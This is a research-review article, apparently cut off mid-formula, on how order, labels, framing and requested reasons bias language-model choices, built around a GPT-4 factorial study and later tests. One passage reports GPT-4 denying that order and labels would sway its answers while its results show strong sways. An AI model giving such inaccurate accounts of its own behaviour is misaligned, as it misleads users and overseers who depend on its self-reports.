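# How the order, labels, framing and requested reasons in a prompt bias language model answers

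## Choice architecture, and what it means for a prompt

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. People often ask these models to choose between options, such as which of two job applicants is stronger, which diagnosis fits the symptoms, or which answer a voter would tick in a poll. Whoever writes the prompt, the text that puts the question to the model, has to make some choices that should not affect the answer. To compare two applicants, the writer must put one first, give each a name or a letter, ask either who is stronger or who is weaker, and decide whether to ask for reasons.

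Psychologists and economists have studied the same incidental decisions in human choice for decades. They call them choice architecture, meaning the way someone presents options, as distinct from the options themselves. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the term in 2008, and Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, use "choice architect" for anyone who creates the environment in which other people decide. Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond nudges*, compare this to the architecture of buildings, where the placement of doors and staircases affects what people do inside, and say there is no neutral way to present a choice either. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, applied the idea to language models and called it "prompt architecture".

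### Order, labels, framing and reasons in human choice

Elections give unusually clean evidence on order because some places randomize the ballot. California draws a random alphabet before each election and lists the candidates by it, so chance decides who is listed first. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) uses data from 29,076 local elections there. Candidates listed first took 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%, but most of that gap arises because a crowded race adds many low-scoring candidates to the second group and only one to the first. Among races with the same number of candidates, being listed first adds 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote, and it raises the chance of winning by about five points.

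*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments in Gallup telephone surveys, where respondents hear the two options instead of reading them. The option that came last mostly had the advantage, so being listed first does not always help.

Labels can bias choices, as the cola war showed. Pepsi and Coca-Cola both ran blind taste tests with glasses marked with letters such as M and Q, and each company found that people preferred its own drink. Kaswell (2011) recounts that, in one of its replies, Coca-Cola offered people Coke in two glasses with different marks, and they reported liking one better. *The taste test and confounding variables* summarizes a similar 1983 study by Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks, in which sixty people drank the same cola from cups marked L and S and overwhelmingly reported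 that the cola in cup S tasted better.

Numbers can have this effect too, though it is less clear that people are then making a mistake. In *Rating scales*, a paper reporting three experiments, people rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves between 0 and 5. On a scale from −5 to +5 with the same words at each end, only 13% placed themselves in the matching range of −5 to 0. Respondents apparently used the numbers to work out what the words meant, and −5 suggests outright failure, while 0 suggests only a lack of success.

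The standard example of framing is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people and to pick one of two programmes against it. The first group of students (152 people) read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. The second group (155 people) read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% chose C.

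But C is the same option as A, because if 200 of the 600 live, 400 die. D is likewise the same as B, and since a third of 600 is 200, the gamble and the sure thing save the same number on average. Counting deaths instead of survivors turned a large majority for the sure thing into a large majority for the gamble. Expertise doesn't protect against this either. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a study of lung cancer treatments in which the share favouring radiation over surgery rose from 18% to 44% when the same statistics gave deaths instead of survivals. The shift was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

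Asking people for their reasons also changes what they choose, in more than one way. Brucks and Toubia cite research in which people who feel accountable for a decision rely less on incidental cues. They also cite a 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues in which giving reasons led people to choose options whose merits are easy to put into words, such as a humorous poster rather than an abstract one, even when they liked those options less.

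### What counts as a bias

Theories of rational choice rule out most of these shifts by assumption. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, splits the assumption into description invariance, meaning that a preference should not depend on how the options are described, and procedure invariance, meaning that it should not depend on how people are asked. His main example of procedure invariance failing is an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered players two bets. One gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. Yet of those who chose the safer bet, 87% then set a higher selling price on the other one. Choosing and pricing should both show which bet a person values more,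 but here they gave opposite results.

For prompts, Brucks and Toubia use the single term "procedure invariance" for both halves of the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a judgment should yield the same judgment.

Answers can break this norm without being biased. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would often contradict itself, but over many questions it would pick the first option about half the time and its errors would cancel out. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) found that people's violations of the norm were "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". A systematic error has a direction, so asking more questions in the same layout measures it more precisely but doesn't remove it.

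Brucks and Toubia gave the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of options, varying which came first independently of what the options were. It picked the first option 63% of the time. We can tell this is wrong without knowing the right answers, because the better option came first as often as second, so a chooser who went by content alone would pick the first about 50% of the time. Chance cannot explain the gap, because a fair coin tossed a thousand times rarely lands heads less than 47% or more than 53% of the time, and GPT-4 gave more than five thousand answers. This is statistical bias, an error that comes from the method of asking and pushes answers in one direction.

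"Bias" in discussions of AI more often means social prejudice, as when a model associates "nurse" with women and "doctor" with men. A test for prejudice changes the person in the question and keeps the layout fixed, whereas a test for order bias, a pull towards an option because of where it is listed, keeps the options fixed and swaps their places. The two biases can overlap, because order can affect social groups differently. Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first on the Californian ballot gained non-white candidates 1.9 points and white candidates 1.2. A user who habitually lists a favourite first can likewise get it back from a model as if it were independent advice.

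### How a language model picks an option

Software splits the whole prompt, including a multiple-choice question's options and formatting, into one sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. From this sequence, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If the question ends by asking for a letter, most of the probability will go to the letters listed. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An option's content, letter and position in the list all enter the same calculation, and no step removes the letter or position.

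If the model writes its reasons before the answer letter, those reasons also influence the letter. The same goes for a thinking model, which writes an extended chain of reasoning before it answers. Reasons written after the letter cannot change it.

How the software picks a token depends on a setting called temperature. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

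where the sum runs over all the tokens. Say that at temperature 1 the letter B has a probability of 60% and C has 40%. At temperature 2 the odds flatten to about 55 to 45, and at 0.5 they sharpen to about 69 to 31. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score, which is B every time. Researchers often choose this setting because the same prompt then gives the same answer, or very nearly: tiny numerical differences between runs can still tip a close call.

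Temperature 0 therefore removes sampling noise, the variation from drawing answers at random, but doesn't change the scores. If B scores highest only because of its letter or position, the model still chooses B. The bias can even look larger in a count of answers. If a layout raises B's probability from 50% to 52%, the model chooses B about 52 times in 100 at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0.

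A simplified calculation shows what a 63% win rate for the first option could mean. Let *d* be the first option's lead on content, negative if it is the worse one, and let *b* be a fixed bonus for being listed first. At temperature 0, the model picks the first option whenever *d* + *b* is above zero. Suppose it compares every pair in both orders. When the two options differ by more than *b*, the same option wins both times, so the first position wins one time in two. When they differ by less than *b*, the first position wins both times. If a share *f* of the pairs is this close, the first option wins 50% + *f*/2 of the time, so 63% corresponds to an *f* of about 26%. Under these assumptions, position would decide roughly a quarter of the comparisons, those where the options are close on content, and would not affect the rest.

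### Telling order from label

The calculations above assume that the whole bonus comes from order. In an ordinary prompt that is a guess, because the first option is also labeled A. The table below shows every way to present two dishes under two letters, along with the answers of three imaginary choosers: one who always picks the first line, one who always picks the letter A, and one who wants soup.

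| Layout | First line | Second line | Always takes the first line | Always takes A | Wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Soup | B. Salad | Soup | Soup | Soup |
| 2 | A. Salad | B. Soup | Salad | Salad | Soup |
| 3 | B. Soup | A. Salad | Soup | Salad | Soup |
| 4 | B. Salad | A. Soup | Salad | Soup | Soup |

Layouts 1 and 2 are the usual ones. They reveal a chooser who ignores the food, because the chosen dish changes when the dishes swap places. But a chooser who always picks the first line and one who always picks the letter A give identical answers in both layouts, so asking more questions in them cannot tell the two apart. Their answers differ only in layouts 3 and 4, where B comes first. A study that never uses such layouts can report a selection bias, a preference for certain answer slots, but it cannot determine whether the cause is order bias or label bias, which is a pull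 towards an option because of the letter, number, symbol or word that names it.

With all four layouts, order bias and label bias can be separated by simple arithmetic. Suppose a model chooses the first option 80% of the time when it is labeled A and 60% of the time when it is labeled B. It then chooses the first option 70% of the time overall, 20 points above an even split, which is the order bias. It chooses the option labeled A 80% of the time when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second, or 60% overall, which is a label bias of 10 points. Someone who used only the usual layouts would see the two biases added together as a single lean of 30 points. The most lopsided result that Brucks and Toubia obtained from GPT-4 combines order and label in this way. Asked which of two sets, B or C, was closer to a set A, with the three in alphabetical order, GPT-4 answered B in 91.67% of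 cases, and B was also the first of the two options.

A full factorial design tests every combination of the features it varies, as the table does for order and label. Counterbalancing requires only that each option appear equally often in each position and under each label, so that these influences cancel on average. Layouts 1 and 2 already achieve this, because soup is first once and second once, and is labelled A once and B once. Two prompts are therefore enough for a fair comparison of soup and salad, but finding out what was biasing the answer takes all four.

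The full design quickly becomes much larger than the counterbalanced one. Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, and four letters can be assigned to them in 24 ways, so the full design needs 576 layouts, or 2,304 if the framing and the request for reasons also vary. Counterbalancing needs only four, with each option moving down one slot from one layout to the next. However, it can't detect interactions, such as an order bias that is strong under one set of labels and weak under another.

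## A factorial experiment on four prompt features

The first study by Brucks and Toubia uses a full factorial design on a task borrowed from psychology. The model sees three sets of five items, such as three sets of five countries, and picks which of the last two sets is closer to the first. The task is zero-shot, meaning the prompt gives no worked examples.

One of the prompts lists three sets of five countries, called Set A, Set B and Set C. It instructs the model to give a precise answer, without explanation, to whether Set B or Set C is closer to Set A.

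The other 31 prompts about the same fifteen countries change one or more of five things:

| Factor | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of label | Letters (A, B, C) | Symbols (#, %, *) |
| Order of the labels | A, B, C or #, %, * | A, C, B or #, *, % |
| Order of the sets | Set 1, Set 2, Set 3 | Set 1, Set 3, Set 2 |
| Framing | Which set is closer? | Which set is farther? |
| Justification | Answer without an explanation | Answer with an explanation |

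The four features make five factors because labels account for two. Each factor has two settings, which gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts. The reference set always comes first and always carries the label A or #, so "the first option" here means the first of the two candidates, which is the second set in the prompt. The study swaps the labels and the candidate sets independently, which produces the same four layouts as the soup and salad table, so it can separate the effect of order from the effect of the labels.

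Brucks and Toubia drew the triplets at random from lists in six categories, 30 per category. They used 32 prompts for each of the 180 triplets, 5,760 in total. GPT-4 failed to complete the task 313 times, which left 5,447 usable answers. They ran the experiment on the version of GPT-4 dated 13 June 2023, at temperature 0.

### The pull of order and label

GPT-4 chose the first option in 63.21% of cases. When the sets were labeled with letters, it chose B over C in 74.27% of cases. Without bias, both figures would be 50%. The 313 failed prompts cannot explain the preference for the first option, because GPT-4 would still have chosen it 59.8% of the time if it had picked the second option in all of them. When Brucks and Toubia asked GPT-4 directly whether order and labels would influence its answer, it replied that they would not.

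They call any such effect "definitionally biased". The better set comes first as often as second, so content cannot cause a preference for either position, as the previous section explained. Here the better set also carries each label equally often, so content cannot cause a preference for B over C either.

The argument applies only to order and label, because framing and justification have no 50% baseline to depart from. A model required to give reasons might change its answer because it compared the sets more carefully, which would not be an error. For framing and justification, the study measures whether they strengthen or weaken the effects of order and label.

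One of the published figures is wrong. To show that symbols reduce label bias, the paper compares how often GPT-4 chose % over * (54.16%) with how often it chose B (63.21%). But 63.21% is the rate for the first option. The rate for B must lie between 68.60% and 79.68%, its rates under the two framings. The correct figure is 74.27%, which makes the gap 20 points rather than nine, so symbols reduced label bias by more than the paper reports.

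### How the features change one another

| Prompts | First option chosen | B chosen over C (letters only) |
|---|---|---|
| With letters | 53.55% | 74.27% |
| With symbols | 73.35% | – |
| Asking which is closer | 70.36% | 79.68% |
| Asking which is farther | 56.37% | 68.60% |
| Without reasons | 67.87% | 78.76% |
| With reasons | 58.28% | 69.50% |

The biggest change in the first-option column comes from the kind of label. Order adds 3.55 points to an even split when the labels are letters and 23.35 points when they are symbols. The label B adds 24.27 points, and the label % adds 4.16.

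Running the arithmetic of the previous section backwards gives a rough rate for each layout. It is rough because it ignores the failed prompts.

| Candidates, in the order listed | First option chosen, approximately |
|---|---|
| B, then C | 78% |
| C, then B | 29% |
| %, then * | 78% |
| *, then % | 69% |

Replacing the letters with symbols while keeping the usual order does not reduce GPT-4's bias toward the first option, which it picks about 78% of the time either way. Most of the bias comes from the label when the options have letters and from the position when they have symbols.

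Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), a press release about the study, says the tools favour the first option "regardless of how the prompt is written". But when C came before B, GPT-4 chose the first option only about 29% of the time. The first option stays above 50% in every row of the larger table, but those rows are averages over both label orders. The press release also attributes the 5,447 answers to AI systems in general, when all of them came from GPT-4.

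Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 relies more on order when labels are weak cues. They cite *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which put questions from a US census survey to older models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA and shuffled positions and letters independently. Replacing A, B and C with letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N, reduced label bias somewhat and increased order bias substantially. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters.

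If one candidate is closer to the reference set, the other is farther away, so a consistent model should switch its answer when the framing changes from "closer" to "farther". The rates at which it chose the first option under the two framings would then add up to 100%, but GPT-4's add up to about 127%. Its rates for the label B add up to about 148%, so in at least 48% of matched pairs of lettered prompts, allowing for failed prompts, GPT-4 named set B as both the closer and the farther set.

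Brucks and Toubia offer two possible reasons why the biases are stronger when the prompt asks which set is closer rather than which is farther. The model may treat a set's label and position as part of the set. B is nearer to A in the alphabet than C is, and the first candidate is nearer to the reference set on the page. Alternatively, "closer" may be the more common question, and people rely more on shortcuts when something is familiar. The first explanation could at most account for the difference between the two questions. If only nearness in the alphabet and on the page mattered, GPT-4 should favor C and the second option when asked which set is farther, but it still chose B and the first option more often than not.

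Asking for reasons lowered both biases by nine or ten points but didn't eliminate either. The prompt asked for an answer "with an explanation", which didn't specify whether the explanation should come before the verdict. Reasons written after the verdict can't change it (see the previous section), but the request for reasons can, because it is part of the prompt.

The conditions that strengthen the biases can occur together, as they did in the prompts that produced the 91.67% rate for B. Brucks and Toubia note that many users probably ask which set is closer by default.

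### GPT-3 and Llama 3.1

They repeated the experiment on GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, and on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option chosen | 53.16% | 63.21% | 58.14% |
| B chosen over C | 64.10% | 74.27% | 76.70% |
| % chosen over * | 77.15% | 54.16% | 76.73% |

All three models favour the first option, the label B and the symbol %, but the size of each bias varies between models. Using symbols as labels nearly removed label bias in GPT-4, made no difference to it in Llama 3.1 and increased it in GPT-3. Llama 3.1 was most biased when the prompt used the symbols in the order #, %, * and asked which set was closer. It chose % in 179 of those 180 cases (99.44%). Asking for reasons weakened order bias in GPT-4 but strengthened it in GPT-3. A user would therefore have to find the least biased wording separately for each of these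 models.

Two of the three models had a strong preference between the labels % and *, which is hard to reconcile with Brucks and Toubia's explanation of label bias. They suggest that models favour common tokens, and so prefer B to C, and that unusual labels weaken the effect. Both % and * are unusual labels for a set of countries, so by this explanation the preference should have been weak in every model. Perhaps % was much more common than * in the text those two models learned from, but the experiment didn't test this.

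The paper also says that label bias was stronger in GPT-3 than in GPT-4. This is true for symbols but not for letters, where the figure was 64.10% for GPT-3 and 74.27% for GPT-4. The claim seems true for letters only when GPT-3 is compared with the mistaken figure of 63.21% for GPT-4. With the correct figure, two of the three biases were stronger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3. This supports the paper's broader point that a newer model isn't necessarily less biased, though comparing two models can't establish a trend.

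### How far the results carry

Study 1 used one kind of task, and its comparisons were close to arbitrary. Two random sets of five countries will often be about equally similar to a third, and a model with no basis for choosing between them must still pick one. If it always picks the first option in such cases, it is statistically biased, but the user loses very little. The harm is greater when order leads the model to pick the worse option, as could happen with two job applicants. The simplicity of the sets seems not to matter much, since GPT-4 chose the first option 64.29% of the time in the second study, which used single words.

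In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) describe a way to tell whether a model picked arbitrarily or order overrode its preference. They first ask the model to choose at temperature 0 with the options in each order. If the same option wins both times, the preference is robust. If the choice changes, they ask many more times at temperature 1, showing each order equally often. An even split suggests that the model was indifferent and used position to break the tie. If one option wins more than half the time, the model preferred it, but order hid that preference at temperature 0. In tests on résumés and on paint colours for a child's room, order sometimes led a model to pick the option it otherwise ranked lower. Study 1 ran only at temperature 0, so we can't tell from its answers how many of GPT-4's choices were ties.

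The experiment varied the prompts and counted the model's answers, so it doesn't show why these effects happen, as Brucks and Toubia say themselves. The explanations based on token frequency, familiar questions and nearness on the page are all guesses made after seeing the results.

The models are also old by now. The best comparison with current ones is *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026), which asked four models which of two personal qualities a future update should improve. Yazan showed every pair in both orders, always labelled the first option A, and turned off extended reasoning. Among pairs with a clear answer, swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5.

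The calculation that turned a first-option rate of 63% into 26% of pairs also gives a comparable figure for GPT-4 in Study 1. With B listed before C, a rate of about 78% means that at least 56% of pairs flipped, and the 91.67% rate means at least 83%. All four of Yazan's models flipped in a smaller share of pairs. The tasks differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but flips in nearly half of the pairs are still a lot for a model released three years later.

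Other recent results are just as uneven. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had small models pick the best of three or four images. A model with four billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) chose the first image in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance. Further tests ruled out the letter labels as the cause. A model with eight billion parameters showed almost no order bias. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order and label effects were mostly small, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the main exception. It leaned 15.8 points towards the first-listed option when it restated its answer freely, and 23.3 points towards the last-listed one when it had to answer yes or no. Changing the form of the question thus reversed its order bias, a larger interaction than any Brucks and Toubia reported for GPT-4's order bias.

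Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, took the factorial approach furthest. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, each playing five different characters. For every character and question, they crossed five versions each of the character's wording, the instructions, the question's wording and the answer symbols, giving 5⁴ = 625 prompts. In most models, changing the instructions or the symbols changed the answers more than rewording the character or the question did. For many questions, these supposedly irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation than the character the model was playing. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instructions and Llama models to the symbols. Much of the remaining variation came from interactions between the parts of the prompt, which varying one part at a time would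 have missed.

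## Order: when an option's place in the list changes the answer

Brucks and Toubia gave GPT-4 comparisons with no correct answer, so they could measure its order bias only by how often it chose the first option. When one option is correct, researchers can also measure how much a model's accuracy falls as that option moves down the list.

A chooser is permutation invariant if rearranging the options never changes which one it picks. Let *f*(*q*, *π*) be the option, identified by its content, that a model picks for question *q* when the options appear in order *π*. Permutation invariance requires

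*f*(*q*, *π*) = *f*(*q*, *π*′)

for every question and every pair of orders *π* and *π*′. Order bias is a failure of this condition that favours some positions over others.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, use a weaker condition, which requires only that a model's accuracy over a whole set of questions stay the same. They put the correct answer in the same slot for every question, record the accuracy, and repeat this for each slot. If *a*ₖ is the accuracy with the correct answer in slot *k*, their measure is the best result minus the worst:

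Δ = max *a*ₖ − min *a*ₖ

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly wherever the correct option appears, and picks the first of four options on the rest. It scores 100% when the correct answer is always first and 60% when it is always in one of the other slots, so Δ is 40 points.

### Accuracy as the correct answer moves

Li and colleagues tested eight models, with their thinking modes off, on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They prompted the models either to answer directly or to reason step by step first, with either no worked examples or five. They also ran the step-by-step prompt without examples on 1,425 questions in each of four other languages. The table gives Δ in percentage points.

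| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples | Average of Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
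| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 9.2 |

The 56.9-point gap comes from the smallest model, whose accuracy fell sharply when the correct answer moved from A to B. The worked examples probably widened the gap, which was 15.3 points without them. Li and colleagues point out that examples can add bias if some letters are the correct answer in them more often than others.

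They conclude that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model is clearly the most biased, but the trend among the others is weak. Averaged over the four English prompts, Δ is 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 6.6 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. In the other languages, GPT-5.2 has the same average as Qwen3-8B.

For some models, the gap depended heavily on the language. With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.9 to 29.5 in Arabic. With so few questions per language, an unbiased model could show a gap of a point or two by chance, but not one of 20. A model that passes an order test in English may therefore fail it in another language.

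Li and colleagues also report that thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias", but they base this on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, with their thinking modes on. Thinking made V3.2's accuracy more even across the slots, while V4 already had little bias without it.

The letters always ran from A to D down the page, so the table shows selection bias and can't separate order from label.

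In a second task, Li and colleagues gave models twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at five different points in the sequence. Most models did best when it was near the beginning or the end, a pattern called "lost in the middle". The paper cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points from this effect. GPT-5.2 lost between 1.2 and 2.7 points, depending on the language. In the multiple-choice task, by contrast, accuracy was usually highest when the correct answer came first, and putting it last gave no similar advantage.

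### Stable scores and changing answers

Many robustness tests shuffle the options at random and compare the scores before and after. This can miss even a severe order bias. On four-option questions, a model that knows 60% of the answers and otherwise picks the first option would score about 70% in any random order, because the correct answer comes first in a quarter of the questions it doesn't know. Between two independent shuffles, about 7.5% of its answers would change from right to wrong and another 7.5% from wrong to right, leaving the score unchanged.

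*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight thinking models on 1,037 questions from past versions of the American law school admission test. Shuffling the five options changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right in six larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 25% to 30% in two small models. Gains and losses were nearly equal, so Ku concludes that the small models were answering partly at random rather than by position.

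The equal gains and losses don't establish this, because the imaginary model has them too. Two of Ku's other results are better evidence. First, the models' answers were spread fairly evenly over the letters A to E, which is consistent with no preference, whereas a model that fell back on the first option would have chosen A too often. Second, when the small models were asked the same question five times with the options in the same order, they gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of the questions, so many of their answers would have changed without any shuffling.

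*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of order from the variation between repeated runs. The researchers asked newer models 1,700 difficult questions in eight orders (the original, its reverse and six random ones), then eight times in the original order. Each option kept its identifier when it moved. Every model's accuracy varied by less than three points across the orders, but individual answers changed much more. Reversing the options changed 170 of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol. The model lost 56 correct answers, gained 62, and switched from one wrong answer to another 52 times, so its score rose by only six questions.

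Most of this instability would have occurred without reordering. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer at least once on 18% of the questions when they were repeated with the options in the same order. Across the six language models in the study, reordering the options raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points compared with repeating them in the same order.

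The result was very different for Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to the options directly instead of writing out an answer, and for twelve imitations of it. When the order was fixed, one imitation answered every question the same way all eight times. Yet 23.2% of its initially correct answers became wrong in at least one other order. Its answers varied only when the order did, so random sampling can't explain these errors. Repeating a question with the options in the same order is therefore a poor test of whether order affects a model.

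### Comparisons that call for judgment

Order effects are often larger when a model must decide which of two texts or images is better. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) reported this in *The Order Effect* for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. When the models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, swapping the sentences lowered GPT-4o's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.74 to 0.72 and left GPT-4o mini's at 0.67. When they predicted which of two long answers a person would prefer, swapping the answers lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.53 to 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.56 to 0.51. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

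Guan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini whether a son who builds a Lego castle or a daughter who designs a Lego garden is smarter. They asked once in each order, and the model chose the child listed first both times. Two calls are too few to rule out chance, but the example shows how someone who saw only one answer could mistake an order effect for gender bias.

Seo's image-selection experiment shows how such a bias can lead to worse choices. When asked for a picture of a Chilean family lunch, the smaller model chose the first of three images in every order, so its choice had a human rating of 0, 0.50 or 0.83 out of 1, depending only on which image came first. The model chose the same image in all three orders for 121 of the 300 requests, and those choices scored 0.141 above the average candidate. For the other 179 requests, its choice in the original order scored 0.030 below average,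 slightly worse than picking at random.

The model still favoured the first image when the format changed. It chose that image 44.8% of the time when asked to name only its choice instead of ranking all the images, and 51.8% when two-character codes replaced the letters, compared with the 27.8% expected by chance. A model can also be sensitive to order without consistently favouring any position. The larger model's choice changed with the order on 43% of requests, even though it had no overall preference for the first slot. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the software always took the highest-scoring token.

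Much stronger models also show order bias in a test of scientific judgment. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) copied experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and added one deliberate flaw to each copy, such as letting test data leak into training. A typical design had about 1,050 words, and the edit changed about 2% of them. Models saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to pick the sounder design each time.

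Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with thinking on, was right in about 66% of individual comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. For another 47%, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. When the models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound design first, which means they picked the first design both times. The newer Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs.

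Opus 4.6 usually still considered the content when the order changed its answer. The researchers had another model check the pairs that Opus got right in only one order, and in 92% of them, Opus's reasoning for its correct answer identified the planted flaw. In one example, a model criticized a design for excluding failures from a calculation when the sound design came first, then praised the same exclusion when the sound design came second. Several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second, even on pairs they got right in both orders. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model judges the sound one.

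The models in this test were also thinking, so these results limit the claim that thinking models are nearly immune to order effects. Giving a model more room to think did raise its accuracy. Scoring each design separately eliminates order effects, but every model then identified the sounder design 4 to 19 points less often than in the individual paired comparisons.

### Whether close decisions explain the difference

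A simple explanation is that order matters only when the model rates the options about equally, as in the first section's calculation with a fixed bonus for the first option. Order would then rarely change the answer to an exam question when the model strongly favors one option, but it would often change the choice between two similar research designs.

Song and colleagues' results partly support this. When the order of ten options changed, the Jev imitation whose answers never varied in a fixed order lost 18.2% of its initially correct answers on easy questions and 44.9% on hard ones. GPT-6.1-sol kept 88.9% of its initially correct answers through all eight orders overall, and 98.4% on questions that every model in the comparison had first answered correctly. Difficulty isn't quite the same as closeness, though, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed its answers less often on hard questions than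 on easy ones.

In Seo's experiment, the closeness of the images' human ratings made little difference. The small model's choice changed with the order for 62.8% of requests when the ratings were most similar and for 53.6% when they were furthest apart. If order affected only near-ties, the second figure should be much lower. But two images that people rate very differently could get nearly equal scores from a weak model, so the result doesn't rule out an explanation based on the model's own scores.

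The research designs present a different problem for this explanation, because models sometimes assessed the same flaw differently depending on which design they read first. A fixed bonus could change which option a model chooses, but not how it assesses each one. In these cases order seems to change the comparison itself, so a design that looks clearly better when listed first may not look better when listed second.

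Other differences between the tests probably contribute to the contrast. Exam options are short, while the designs are long, and Guan and colleagues found that longer inputs generally went with larger order effects. A model that gets 98% of the exam right also has few answers left to change. Ebadian and colleagues made their test harder by removing pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders, which also excluded many of the pairs least sensitive to order. The 47% figure for Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't show how often order would change its verdict on an ordinary pair of research designs.

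### How position enters the calculation

Current language models are transformers, which process a prompt's tokens through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from the prompt's tokens. In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the first option in a list without information from the second, but uses the first when processing the second. Swapping the two options changes the calculation even if their wording stays the same.

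One-directional attention also gives early tokens more influence as the layers accumulate. Take three tokens and suppose that each draws equally on every token it can reach. The third token's information then comes from these sources:

| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |

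In the second layer, token 3 draws on token 1 directly and also on token 2, which already contains information from token 1. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as a graph whose arrows all run forwards, so that only the first token has a path to every other one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of attention layers whose weights stay within bounds, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the tokens mean.

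Position encoding, the method by which a model keeps track of where tokens are, usually pulls the other way. In one version, each additional token of distance multiplies the attention weight by *e*⁻ᵐ, where *m* sets the strength of the penalty. Distant tokens get less weight in any single layer, but there are more indirect routes from them through the layers. Wu and colleagues showed that the influence of a token at distance *x* after *t* layers is roughly proportional to

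C(*t* + *x*, *x*) · *e*⁻ˣᵐ

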